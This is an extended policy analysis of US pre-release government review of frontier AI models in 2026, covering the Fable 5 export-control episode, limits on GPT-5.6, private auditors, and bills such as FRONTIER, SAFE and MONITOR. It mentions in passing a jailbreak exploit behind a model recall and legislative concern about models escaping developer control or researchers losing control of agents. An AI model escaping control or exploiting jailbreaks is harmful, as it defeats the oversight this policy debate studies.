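Sacks stopped worrying about speed, at least for a while, once the review limit fell from 90 days to 30. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports a post in which he said companies could now comply without delaying their releases. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes more of the post, including his statement that the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for an update like the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

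The timing of a 30-day review determines whether it delays a release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1 and plans a month of its own safety tests. If the government tests the model during the same month, the developer can still release it on April 1. If the government waits for the tested version, the review begins on April 1 and pushes the release to May. In August officials told companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the longer schedule more likely.

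Sacks's assurance about small updates did not hold through the month. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities, even though its name suggests a minor revision of GPT-5.5. Companies choose version numbers for their own reasons, so officials could hardly have relied on those numbers.

The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, pointed out that the June limits slowed the release of models but not their development. OpenAI could still use GPT-5.6 to build its successor. If the race with China is about capability, a month's delay should make little difference, unless the review also keeps the developer's own staff from using the model, as Nolan suspected it might.

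Delaying a release costs the developer money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, explains why in *What Should Be Done*, a June 26 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. A developer spends an enormous sum training a frontier model and earns much of it back in the few months before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day delay uses up a quarter of it. Ball also warned that investors might panic if Washington kept restricting models to a hundred or so approved companies, because the industry was building data centres to serve a global market. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days, too soon for a real test of this prediction. Ball had an interest in the matter, since he was about to join OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports.

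If every developer of closed models waits the same 30 days, their relative positions stay roughly the same. They fall behind only developers who don't wait, which under the August framework means anyone releasing open weights. Review harms competition among closed developers when some wait longer than others, and outsiders can't check whether that happens while the rules and results are secret.

### More arbitrary than Biden's policy?

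Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the Trump administration has ended up with something worse than the Biden policy it scrapped. Nolan quotes him predicting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's system.

Thierer has a good case on arbitrariness. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share their safety test results. But it did not require them to seek approval, and its threshold, an amount of computing power, was public, so a company could tell whether the rule applied to it. Trump's framework is formally voluntary, but its threshold is secret.

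The burden is harder to compare. A company that takes part in the framework loses a few weeks at most, if officials keep to the terms. In June, before the framework existed, Anthropic had to withdraw its newest product for 19 days, whereas no developer had to withdraw a model under Biden. Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, was referring to the June withdrawal when he called Trump's approach far more damaging than anything Biden had tried, including export controls on chips and model weights. He described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved, according to PYMNTS. His agreement with Thierer is notable because only Khan could be expected to defend the Biden administration.

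Arbitrary rules are a particular problem when officials have favourites. The Cato Institute (2026) raised this danger in June and added in July that the risk of retaliation is especially high with AI because people use it to express opinions. The administration's quarrels with Anthropic make retaliation a practical concern, and when the process is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision reflects a grudge or a judgement about risk.

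Ball traces the arbitrariness to the administration's earlier neglect. For a year, he writes, some officials and their allies had played down the dangers of frontier AI or mocked them. A draft executive order that leaked about seven months before his essay called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". When Mythos made the risk hard to dismiss, most of the people who had to respond were new to the subject, and Ball knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. The administration had hired someone from the industry to run CAISI but fired them within days. CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis, though they tested Anthropic's revised safeguards before Fable 5 returned.

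Ball calls the security concerns serious and does not think officials were wrong to act. He also rejects the claim, which he attributes to the investor Marc Andreessen and others, that people who warned about AI risk brought on the crackdown. He objects that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get a model released. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request until they had a standard. But the lack of a published standard also left them free to approve models, and they cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks.

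### Private auditors

Ball would start from the safety frameworks that the leading developers already publish, which explain what dangers each company tests for and what it will do about them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring such frameworks, and Ball wants a similar federal law. Expert private auditors would then check that each company follows its framework and examine how it uses unreleased models to develop new ones.

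The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants. Ball prefers private bodies because they can pay more than the civil service, buy computing power quickly and try new methods, such as continuous audits that use AI. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than an American agency. Certification could be compulsory, or the government could reward it with some protection from lawsuits or access to federal contracts.

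None of this would end government testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that Ball and Frazier had earlier called for a period in which officials could "kick the tires" of a new model. Ball still wants the security agencies to work closely with developers, but he doesn't think they should act as regulators.

His plan also regulates the company instead of the model. Developers produce many models, the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling, and future models may change every day or differ for every user. An auditor who is always inside the company would not need to decide when a 30-day period begins or how much a model can change before it needs another review.

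The obvious weakness is that auditors would be checking companies against rules the companies had written. Ball concedes this but answers that nobody else can yet write better rules, and that after a few years of audits the auditors would know enough to agree on common standards. That is plausible if the auditors are independent, but Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) doubts their independence in a critique of similar proposals. An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to be lenient. Methods are also a problem, for government testers as well as auditors. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

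Ball's own plan also has a competition problem. He expects that few large corporations would buy from an uncertified developer and that insurers would be reluctant to cover one. He counts this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to stay certified, but it might put start-ups that can't afford the audit at a disadvantage. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who based it on the brokerage industry's self-regulator. If those three companies design the tests, their smaller competitors will again face rules that their rivals wrote.

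### How smaller developers could lose customers

Smaller and open-weight developers object first that their larger competitors have seen the framework and they have not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited the draft, and the final version included at least one of their requests, the freedom to run A/B tests. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of those conversations. The large companies can therefore plan around terms that their competitors have to guess.

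The next worry is that customers will treat a review as a seal of approval. The framework doesn't certify that a model is safe, but a bank choosing between two models may still prefer the one the NSA has tested, because that choice is easier to defend to its board. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will drift towards closed models they regard as "government-approved".

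An exemption could hurt the companies it spares. A developer of open-weight models avoids the 30 days but may have no way to get the seal. Some think the exemption will still help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. A small developer selling cheap models to other start-ups would probably gain from it, while one bidding for work from hospitals or defence contractors might lose.

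So far, government review hardly works as a seal of approval, because customers can't tell which models have been reviewed. The government publishes no list of them, and OpenAI did not advertise a government review when it launched Astra. The concern about competition would become much more serious if federal agencies began buying only reviewed models, or if developers began advertising the review.

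Free-market groups had warned about this kind of effect from the start. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised it for rejecting mandatory licensing but said that classified benchmarks could still create a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing tends to become a "competitive moat" around established companies.

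The choice of trusted partners also affects competition among customers. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* cites this choice as one sign of a growing government role. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, admitted that it gave officials a way to pick winners and losers, since companies without early access might be less prepared for new attacks. A regional bank left off the list of partners has to defend itself with older tools than a national bank on it. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the security benefit outweighed this drawback.

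### Are customers moving to Chinese models?

Before the White House meeting of August 4, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the administration that its unpredictability was driving customers abroad. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) quotes their prediction that customers "will plan around that uncertainty". They might delay using American models, keep them out of critical work, or adopt Chinese ones as a hedge. In June, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) had warned similarly about foreign sales.

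The senators' argument is partly sound, because a company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, where neither the US government nor the developer can switch it off. The argument is strongest for buyers outside the United States, because Commerce's June directive was aimed at foreign access. Americans who lost Fable 5 could still use older American models.

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the senators missed the main reasons people choose Chinese models. The models are much cheaper, and a company's engineers can retrain them for a particular task. Many businesses don't need the most capable model and see no reason to pay for it. Bresnick did agree that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" made things worse.

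The best example of actual use supports him. DoorDash, the food delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they cost far less. A company mainly worried about losing access to American models would be more likely to move its critical work first.

One company's plan can't settle the question, and neither the senators nor Bresnick gave Gioino market figures. To isolate the effect of unpredictable policy, someone would need to compare use of Chinese models before and after June 12, separate foreign customers from American ones, and account for price changes and new releases. Even then, the effect might take time to appear. Discussing Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* suggested that such conflicts could change how people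 see open models, but that this would take years to become obvious. It is reasonable to claim that unpredictability makes American models less attractive, but it remains unproven that many customers are already moving to Chinese models because of it.

Chinese suppliers carry political risk too. Bresnick said in August that there were early signs of a debate in Beijing about whether to block foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, customers could keep the models they had already downloaded but might get no more updates.

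### Predictability

The usual reply to these critics is that fixed steps are more predictable than the June interventions. Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a similar argument in May, writing that without the order the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Ball had called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

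Ball compares the AI companies' position to that of the cryptocurrency industry in the early 2020s, when even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement.

This is a good answer to Sacks, who in May wanted no new review at all, but a weaker one to Thierer and the smaller developers, because a company can't plan for steps it doesn't know about.

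## The case for public rules set in law

Publishing the August framework would tell developers what to expect, but it would not bind the government. The White House could change it at any time, and a later president could drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's order. Some supporters of government review therefore want Congress to create it by statute. A law could set known standards and put a civilian agency in charge. It could also make officials explain their decisions and let developers challenge them in court.

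### The senators' letter

Gillibrand and the four other Democratic senators dated their letter August 3, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They addressed it to six officials, including Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles and Cairncross, because no single person was in charge. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Gillibrand's office published, they accepted that the June interventions may have responded to real security concerns, but objected to how officials had made the decisions. They argued that because Congress had delegated the export control powers that Commerce used, the administration owed Congress an account of how it was using them.

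The senators gave the administration 30 days to answer nine requests. The most important were for:

- The standards for judging that a model is a national security risk, and the names of the agencies and officials who decide.
- The legal authority for restrictions, including whether officials would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States.
- The steps open to an affected company, such as notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines and an appeal.
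- The way officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability, and how they treat developers of similar models alike.
- The authority for any changes to a model that officials ask for, even informally, and the way they record those requests.

In June, a standard for jailbreaks would have required Commerce to explain why it recalled Fable 5 over an exploit that much weaker models could reproduce. A duty to record requested changes might have revealed what Altman meant by the "many changes" OpenAI made to get GPT-5.6 released.

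The senators wanted these answers only as a stopgap. They wrote that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework" and asked the administration to develop one with Congress.

Two House Republicans shared part of the concern. Six days after the directive against Anthropic, they joined two House Democrats in asking Lutnick for the directive's legal basis and the technical evaluations behind it, according to Congressman Sam Liccardo's office (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Democratic congressman Bennie Thompson told CyberScoop that "political appointees in the White House rather than experts" were making the decisions.

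### Reasons, courts and favouritism

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the framework as, in effect, a licensing system. But it accepts that a president may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Anthropic's models similarly. It proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These conditions would apply under any legal authority, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls.

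The think tank gives two examples of what secret decisions could allow. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that either has happened. But the government has withheld the partners' names even in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, so outsiders could not detect such a decision.

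An appeal would help only if it were fast. The June restrictions on both companies ended within three weeks, while a court case about a technical dispute can take months. A law would need to set a short deadline for the judge as well as the agency. Requiring a written decision might help companies more, since OpenAI had no written decision to challenge in June.

A civilian agency would not remove politics from the reviews either. It could explain its decisions more openly than the NSA, but most of the proposals would put the reviewers in the Commerce Department, whose secretary imposed the June controls. Protection against favouritism would therefore have to come mainly from the agency's written reasons and from the courts.

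### Making the order's review compulsory

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, thinks the June order already contains most of what a good law would need. In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), she concedes that approving AI models is harder than approving medicines. A drug has a fixed formula, while a model's behavior changes with further training, its users and the systems it connects to. Hacking is easier to test than most other dangers because the model either exploits a real flaw or doesn't. She thinks the order solved the hardest technical problem by telling the NSA to build such a test, and that only a political choice remains.

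She mainly objects that a voluntary review can't bind the developer "who would rather not be bound". The leading companies cooperate now, but one of them could stop, and a reckless newcomer might never agree. Meta was already not part of CAISI's testing agreements.

She is right that hacking ability is relatively easy to measure, but officials would still have to decide how much is too much. A compulsory test would not have settled the dispute over how much the Fable 5 jailbreak mattered, but a law could have specified who should decide and how.

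### Proposals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on June 2, the day Trump signed the order. The company wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once it had enough experts and equipment, to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, and could recommend changes but not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

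In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology concludes from a line-by-line reading of the plan that its requirements bind least when CAISI is busiest. In the spring, Neil Chilson described a pace of six models in three months. At that pace, if each review takes 30 days and CAISI can handle one at a time, half the models would go on sale without a finished evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI is late, instead of automatic permission. She also argues that disclosure and lawsuits work reasonably well for most harms but cannot undo a catastrophe.

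CAISI was poorly prepared for such a role. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier removed its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

Demis Hassabis would rely less on the government. In July he proposed a standards body similar to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the leading AI companies would pay for it, and that its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them, with help from government agencies where national security was involved. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of distributing a model in the United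 States.

The plan had unusually broad support. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for the White House, with supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also oversees FINRA. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body, which may explain the choice of an unlikely AI regulator.

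FINRA's record is a reason for caution. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding failures, but a former FINRA enforcement chief has also said that FINRA's fines are too low. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons to begin with voluntary tests but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, along with independent audits.

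### The bills in Congress

Two days after the June order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and required large developers to plan for risks before releasing a model, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

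They replaced it on July 23 with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would cover anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, all covered developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual independent audit. The act would also give the government an emergency power and override state laws in three areas.

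Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19 and promised the full text later. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced the SAFE AI Act the same day (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is now a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, who had signed the August letter, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR goes furthest towards licensing, because a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before public release. It would also let CAISI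 limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves developers the most freedom.

| Proposal | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | Who can block a release? | What is published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | Several government agencies | No | Nobody under the framework, though Commerce has other powers | Nothing so far |
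| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Nobody | Findings and the developer's response |
| Hassabis's proposal | A body that AI companies pay for, with government help | Not at first | The body, in effect, if testing becomes compulsory | System cards, which developers would be encouraged to publish |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes, yearly audits of large developers in the July version | The government | Safety frameworks and transparency reports in the July version |
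| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes | The government, by refusing approval | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Yes | The Secretary of Commerce | — |

Hashim and colleagues do not compare what the newest two bills would make public.

None of the three bills had become law by December 4. Only SAFE has formal support from both parties, and its one Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act, but he had not signed on. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control. Trump could still veto any that pass.

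### Were the bills a response to the summer's events?

The dates and the sponsors' explanations only partly support the view that all these proposals were responses to the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The senators' letter and the Center for American Progress's proposals respond directly to the June interventions, and the Center's proposals also respond to the August framework. OpenAI's blueprint and the first Obernolte–Trahan draft came out before Commerce acted on June 12. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office shows that the draft already included independent verifiers, so their inclusion in FRONTIER cannot be a reaction to the directive.

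FRONTIER's emergency power is a more plausible candidate. *Congress moves at tech pace* treats it as a new "big stick" compared with the June draft, and Obernolte signed the House letter about the directive between that draft and the bill. However, the sponsors gave other reasons for the bill. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte spoke of protecting Americans from catastrophic risk and giving developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office.

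MONITOR would write something like the approval process for GPT-5.6 into law. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising the administration's current approach, but that comparison is their own. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) is mainly about researchers losing control of AI agents and about Congress's failure to regulate social media. SAFE's tests before internal use fit the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, much better than they fit the June disputes, though this is only a resemblance.

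### Delay, outdated tests and lobbying

The most obvious objection to a statute is that Congress may never pass one. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of the three proposals had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

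Companies would still have to wait for clear rules after a law passed. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be late July 2028 if the president signed it at the end of January 2027. But the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. For a year and a half, the government could therefore stop models without most of the rules meant to guide that power, a situation similar to the one companies faced in June.

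Supporters can reply that delay is a reason to start now, and that the August framework was also slow to produce a working procedure. But the executive branch can keep acting in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI ("super intelligence") Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Congress has been debating independent auditors since June.

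A law can also lock in the wrong test. FRONTIER's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to check, and a developer knows in advance whether it applies. But the amount of computing is only a rough sign of danger, and Dean Ball pointed out that the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a developer could eventually build a very capable model below the threshold. The June order uses a direct measure of hacking ability, which tracks the danger better, but its threshold is secret.

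Leaving the tests to an agency would also be much slower than revising the August framework, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its decision when it changes binding rules. Khan sees this process as useful protection because it makes it harder for the companies with the most expertise to rewrite the rules in private. A sensible law might still allow a faster process for the technical tests alone.

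Companies can also weaken a bill before it passes, as in Anthropic's recent lobbying. In June the company proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. By October it was circulating a confidential draft bill that gave the government much narrower power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

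Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic answered that the draft contained "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June.

The high bar would also protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have met it, so Commerce might have had no grounds to recall Fable 5 under such a law. People who think officials overreacted in June may see that as an advantage, while those who think officials were right to act before they had proof of an imminent disaster will see a loophole. Any law that lets the government block a model has to specify how much evidence is required, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in where that requirement is set.

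State laws are the other main target of lobbying. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's blueprint would replace these rules, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them.

Khan warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, developers could for a time face neither state rules nor federal testing. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills included the override of stronger state laws that the companies wanted.

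## Were companies free to refuse?

Supporters of a new law criticise the present arrangement for opposite reasons. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat objects that a voluntary review cannot bind a developer unwilling to take part, while the Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Who is right depends on what a company risks by refusing.

### A licence and a voluntary arrangement

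A licensing system needs a rule that forbids an activity, an official who can permit it and a penalty for acting without permission. An arrangement is voluntary if a company can decline it and end up no worse off than if the government had never proposed it. A developer that skips the government's tests loses only the benefit of seeing the results. If officials responded by imposing export controls, they would be punishing the company for declining.

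By these definitions, the June order is voluntary. It does not forbid any release or penalise companies for skipping a review, and the last clause of Section 3 rules out using that section to create compulsory licensing. The directive to Anthropic ten days later did require a licence, though legally only to export two named models. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, the directive had the same effect as a ban.

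The request to OpenAI fits neither definition well. No rule forbade a general launch of GPT-5.6, and a White House official denied that the company needed permission. But OpenAI waited for officials to clear the launch, and Altman told his staff that the government would approve customers one at a time. Whether OpenAI was free to refuse depends on what officials would have done if it had launched without clearance, which they have never said.

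The order also gives companies reasons to take part without threatening them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that companies that stayed out could face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that "the incentives do the coercing". A company has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, and taking part gives it a competitive advantage because the government has a role in choosing trusted partners.

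A company that stays out of the partner scheme loses only a benefit, so "coercing" is too strong a word for it. The secret threshold puts more pressure on companies. A developer can easily ask whether its model is covered, but once the NSA has confirmed that it is, the developer can't skip the review without officials knowing that it refused.

### The argument that the steps add up to licensing

In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that a series of steps together created a licensing system, though he concedes that no single one did. The order set up a review, and the export controls on Anthropic then showed other companies what could happen to a developer that resisted. Conner calls those controls an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited preview, which Altman announced as "bad news" because the company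 had planned an open launch. Conner writes that when officials cleared the full release in July, they made government approval a formal practice.

One person close to the events told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that "Companies will not screw with the White House." In the same article, an administration official said that anything at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough. The official was anonymous and did not mention a penalty, but the statement came close to a licensing rule and is hard to reconcile with the order Trump had signed eleven days earlier. Dean Ball recalled in Hyperdimensional that he had called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it.

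Conner's argument depends on how other companies interpreted the administration's treatment of Anthropic. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic since the winter, so a company on better terms with it might have expected more patience. Conner also writes that the president now determines the standards that models must meet, but no known term of the framework sets such a standard. The classified benchmark is used only to determine which models are covered.

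J. Benton Heath had offered a different explanation on June 8, before either intervention, in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published by Just Security. He borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A chokepoint is a part of an economic or information network that others cannot do without, so a state that controls access to it has power over them. Heath argues that Trump's second administration governs largely by controlling chokepoints, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through Congress or ordinary rulemaking.

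The chokepoint in the June order is early access to the best models. Heath thinks the leading developers would willingly help the government control that access, because they have invested billions and want protection from competitors. The partner stage has no time limit, so a developer and the government could in theory keep a model from the public indefinitely. On this account, the leading developers have little wish to refuse, while their smaller rivals and the customers left off the list have no say.

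Heath's theory explains OpenAI's early support for the order better than it explains why Anthropic, a leading developer, lost its newest product. He does say, however, that officials also use chokepoints to punish enemies. He predicted that courts would quickly stop any compulsory scheme without a plausible basis in statute, a problem Commerce avoided on June 12 by citing an existing law.

### Why companies might have agreed anyway

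The best reply to Conner is that companies were letting the government test their models long before anyone threatened them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, under a different president. The Next Web describes the CAISI agreements as voluntary commitments that companies could leave at any time, and notes that no regulation let CAISI delay or block a release. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said by June 5, a week before the directive against Anthropic, that it would comply with the June order. Fear of export controls cannot explain that decision, because Commerce had never used them on models.

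Companies also benefit from testing, partly because a review gives them some protection against accusations of carelessness. The Council on Foreign Relations, which Reddy quotes, expected American developers to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". Companies in many industries adopt voluntary standards for the same reason.

But this reply covers only the testing. OpenAI had agreed to let officials examine its models, and officials then asked it to hold back a planned launch. Altman's "bad news" suggests the company would not have chosen the limited preview on its own.

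A later pledge raises the same difficulty. After a roundtable with Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. By early December, the White House's SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It may only have been setting a date for something the companies had promised, but within little more than two months a voluntary commitment had become an instruction with a deadline.

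### Companies that said no

No company is known to have refused a review under the August framework. The closest cases involve other requests.

| Company and request | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring: keep Mythos Preview to approved organisations | Later added about 50 organisations | Officials say they threatened export controls over such a case; a source close to Anthropic says there was no threat |
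| Anthropic, June 12: withdraw Fable 5 | Declined, according to officials; the source close to Anthropic denies it | Export controls the same day |
| OpenAI, June: limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | Agreed, but criticised the process | General release after 13 days |
| Meta, before July: sign a testing agreement | Had not signed | No known penalty |
| Anthropic, September: British safety testing | Declined | No known penalty |

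The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the strongest evidence that refusing was dangerous. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The timing also supports this. Axios' source at Anthropic said the 90 minutes began at 1 p.m., so Lutnick's letter arrived almost three hours after the deadline.

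Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and officials had tested the model. The company objected to withdrawing a product already on sale, not to a review. The case therefore doesn't show what happens to a company that declines testing, but it does show that cooperating with testing did not protect Anthropic afterwards.

Meta's case suggests that a company could stay out of testing altogether. But an official told Axios in June that no other company's model had reached the level set by Mythos, so the administration had less reason to press Meta.

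The British case looks most like a free choice, because Britain has much less power over an American company than Washington does. Anthropic had let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos Preview and Fable 5. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, presumably the same one. However, Conner asked in October whether the August framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Anthropic may have refused the institute because it was cooperating with Washington.

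These cases suggest that a company whose models were not among the most capable could probably have declined testing in the summer of 2026. A company with a model at Mythos's level could not safely refuse a request to hold it back.

### Does export law cover a model on a company's own servers?

The risk of refusing also depends on whether the government's use of export controls, its main means of pressure, is lawful. Commerce gets its export powers mostly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent "is informed" letters to stop sales to particular customers, such as shipments of chips to China. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreign national in the world.

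Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review. One is the rule on military-intelligence users, which covers certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a poor basis for a ban that also applied to Canadians, and Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The other lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is broader, but Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

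In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and distinguishes three things Commerce might claim to control: the model's weights, its answers and access to it.

The weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, are the easiest to treat as technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would apply to foreign employees who work with the weights directly, possibly including the people needed to fix a jailbreak.

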